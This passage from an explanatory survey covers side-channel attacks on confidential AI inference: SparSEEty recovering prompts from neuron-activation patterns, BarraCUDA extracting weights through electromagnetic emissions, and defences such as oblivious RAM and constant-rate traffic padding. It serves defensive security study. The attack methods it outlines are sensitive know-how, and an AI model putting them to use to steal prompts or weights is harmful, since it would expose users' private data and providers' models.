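The usual defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles the table and adds dummy lookups so that the addresses reveal nothing. A conventional version made the tokeniser about 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Because the table never changes, OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. The GPU also starts on the beginning of a prompt while the processor tokenises the rest. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a TDX server with an H100, OTRO matched the unprotected wait for the first token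 on three of four models for prompts of realistic length. The host can still see the prompt's length unless the service rounds lengths up to a few fixed sizes.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered both prompts and answers from a model running on a processor inside a TDX machine. The serving program, PowerInfer, saves time by skipping the weights of neurons that are inactive for the current token, so the host can see which neurons are active. The host then uses a copy of the model to try likely words in order until one produces the same pattern. Watching 100 neurons was enough to recover the text almost exactly, and slowed the victim by only 3.7 to 7.2%.

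This attack does not apply to a model that runs entirely on a GPU, because the host cannot watch accesses to HBM. On a CPU, the simplest defence is to stop skipping weights. In one model that Jo and colleagues cite, skipping had reduced computation by 32%, so stopping would increase it by about 47%.

### A probe near the chip

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it is processing. BarraCUDA, an attack by Horváth and colleagues, used this to recover weights of image-recognition networks from NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras. The attacker holds a probe near the chip, feeds it known inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and records an emission $m_j$ for each. For every possible value of a weight $w$, the attacker predicts the emission $h(w x_j)$ from the multiplication, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the recordings:

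$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w\ \mathrm{corr}\bigl(h(w x_j),\, m_j\bigr).$$

Jetson modules do not have GPU-CC, but it would not prevent this attack anyway, because the GPU has to compute on the real numbers.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable recovery of a language model's weights from a data-centre GPU. Such a GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, which mixes their emissions, and a cooling plate covers the package. The model's size also protects it, because copying 70 billion weights at 1,000 per second would take more than two years. An attacker with that much time at the machine would probably do better to put an interposer on the memory bus and obtain the decryption key. Shielding the chip or randomising the order of its calculations should make the attack harder, but randomising would slow the GPU, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

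### Why the leaks remain

NVIDIA and AMD leave many side channels out of their threat models. When the PAGE404 team reported its findings, NVIDIA replied that it did not consider them a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The first reason is fair, because the spy learned little about the prompts. Nazaraliyev and colleagues rightly object that the second is irrelevant, because their attack uses shared counters and a shared driver and does not need a shared NVLink connection.

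*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that these leaks are by-products of efficiency. Caches, batching and skipped calculations save time because they treat some inputs differently from others, and an observer measures that difference.

A service could in principle hide almost everything from someone watching the network by sending packets of one size at a constant rate. Suppose its answers can be up to 2,000 tokens long and it writes 50 tokens per second. It would send a 128-byte packet every 20 milliseconds for 40 seconds, whatever the answer, for a total of only 256 KB. But if a user got a short answer after eight seconds and sent another question at fifteen, the new question would reveal that the first answer had ended, unless the user's device held it until the 40 seconds were up. The service would also need enough spare GPUs to never fall behind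 schedule.

Inside the server, the same approach would require a program to use the memory, links and driver at a constant rate, filling any gaps with useless work. Giving each customer a separate machine is more practical and prevents other customers from sharing the hardware, but the host still manages the CVM's memory and can see which pages the CVM uses.
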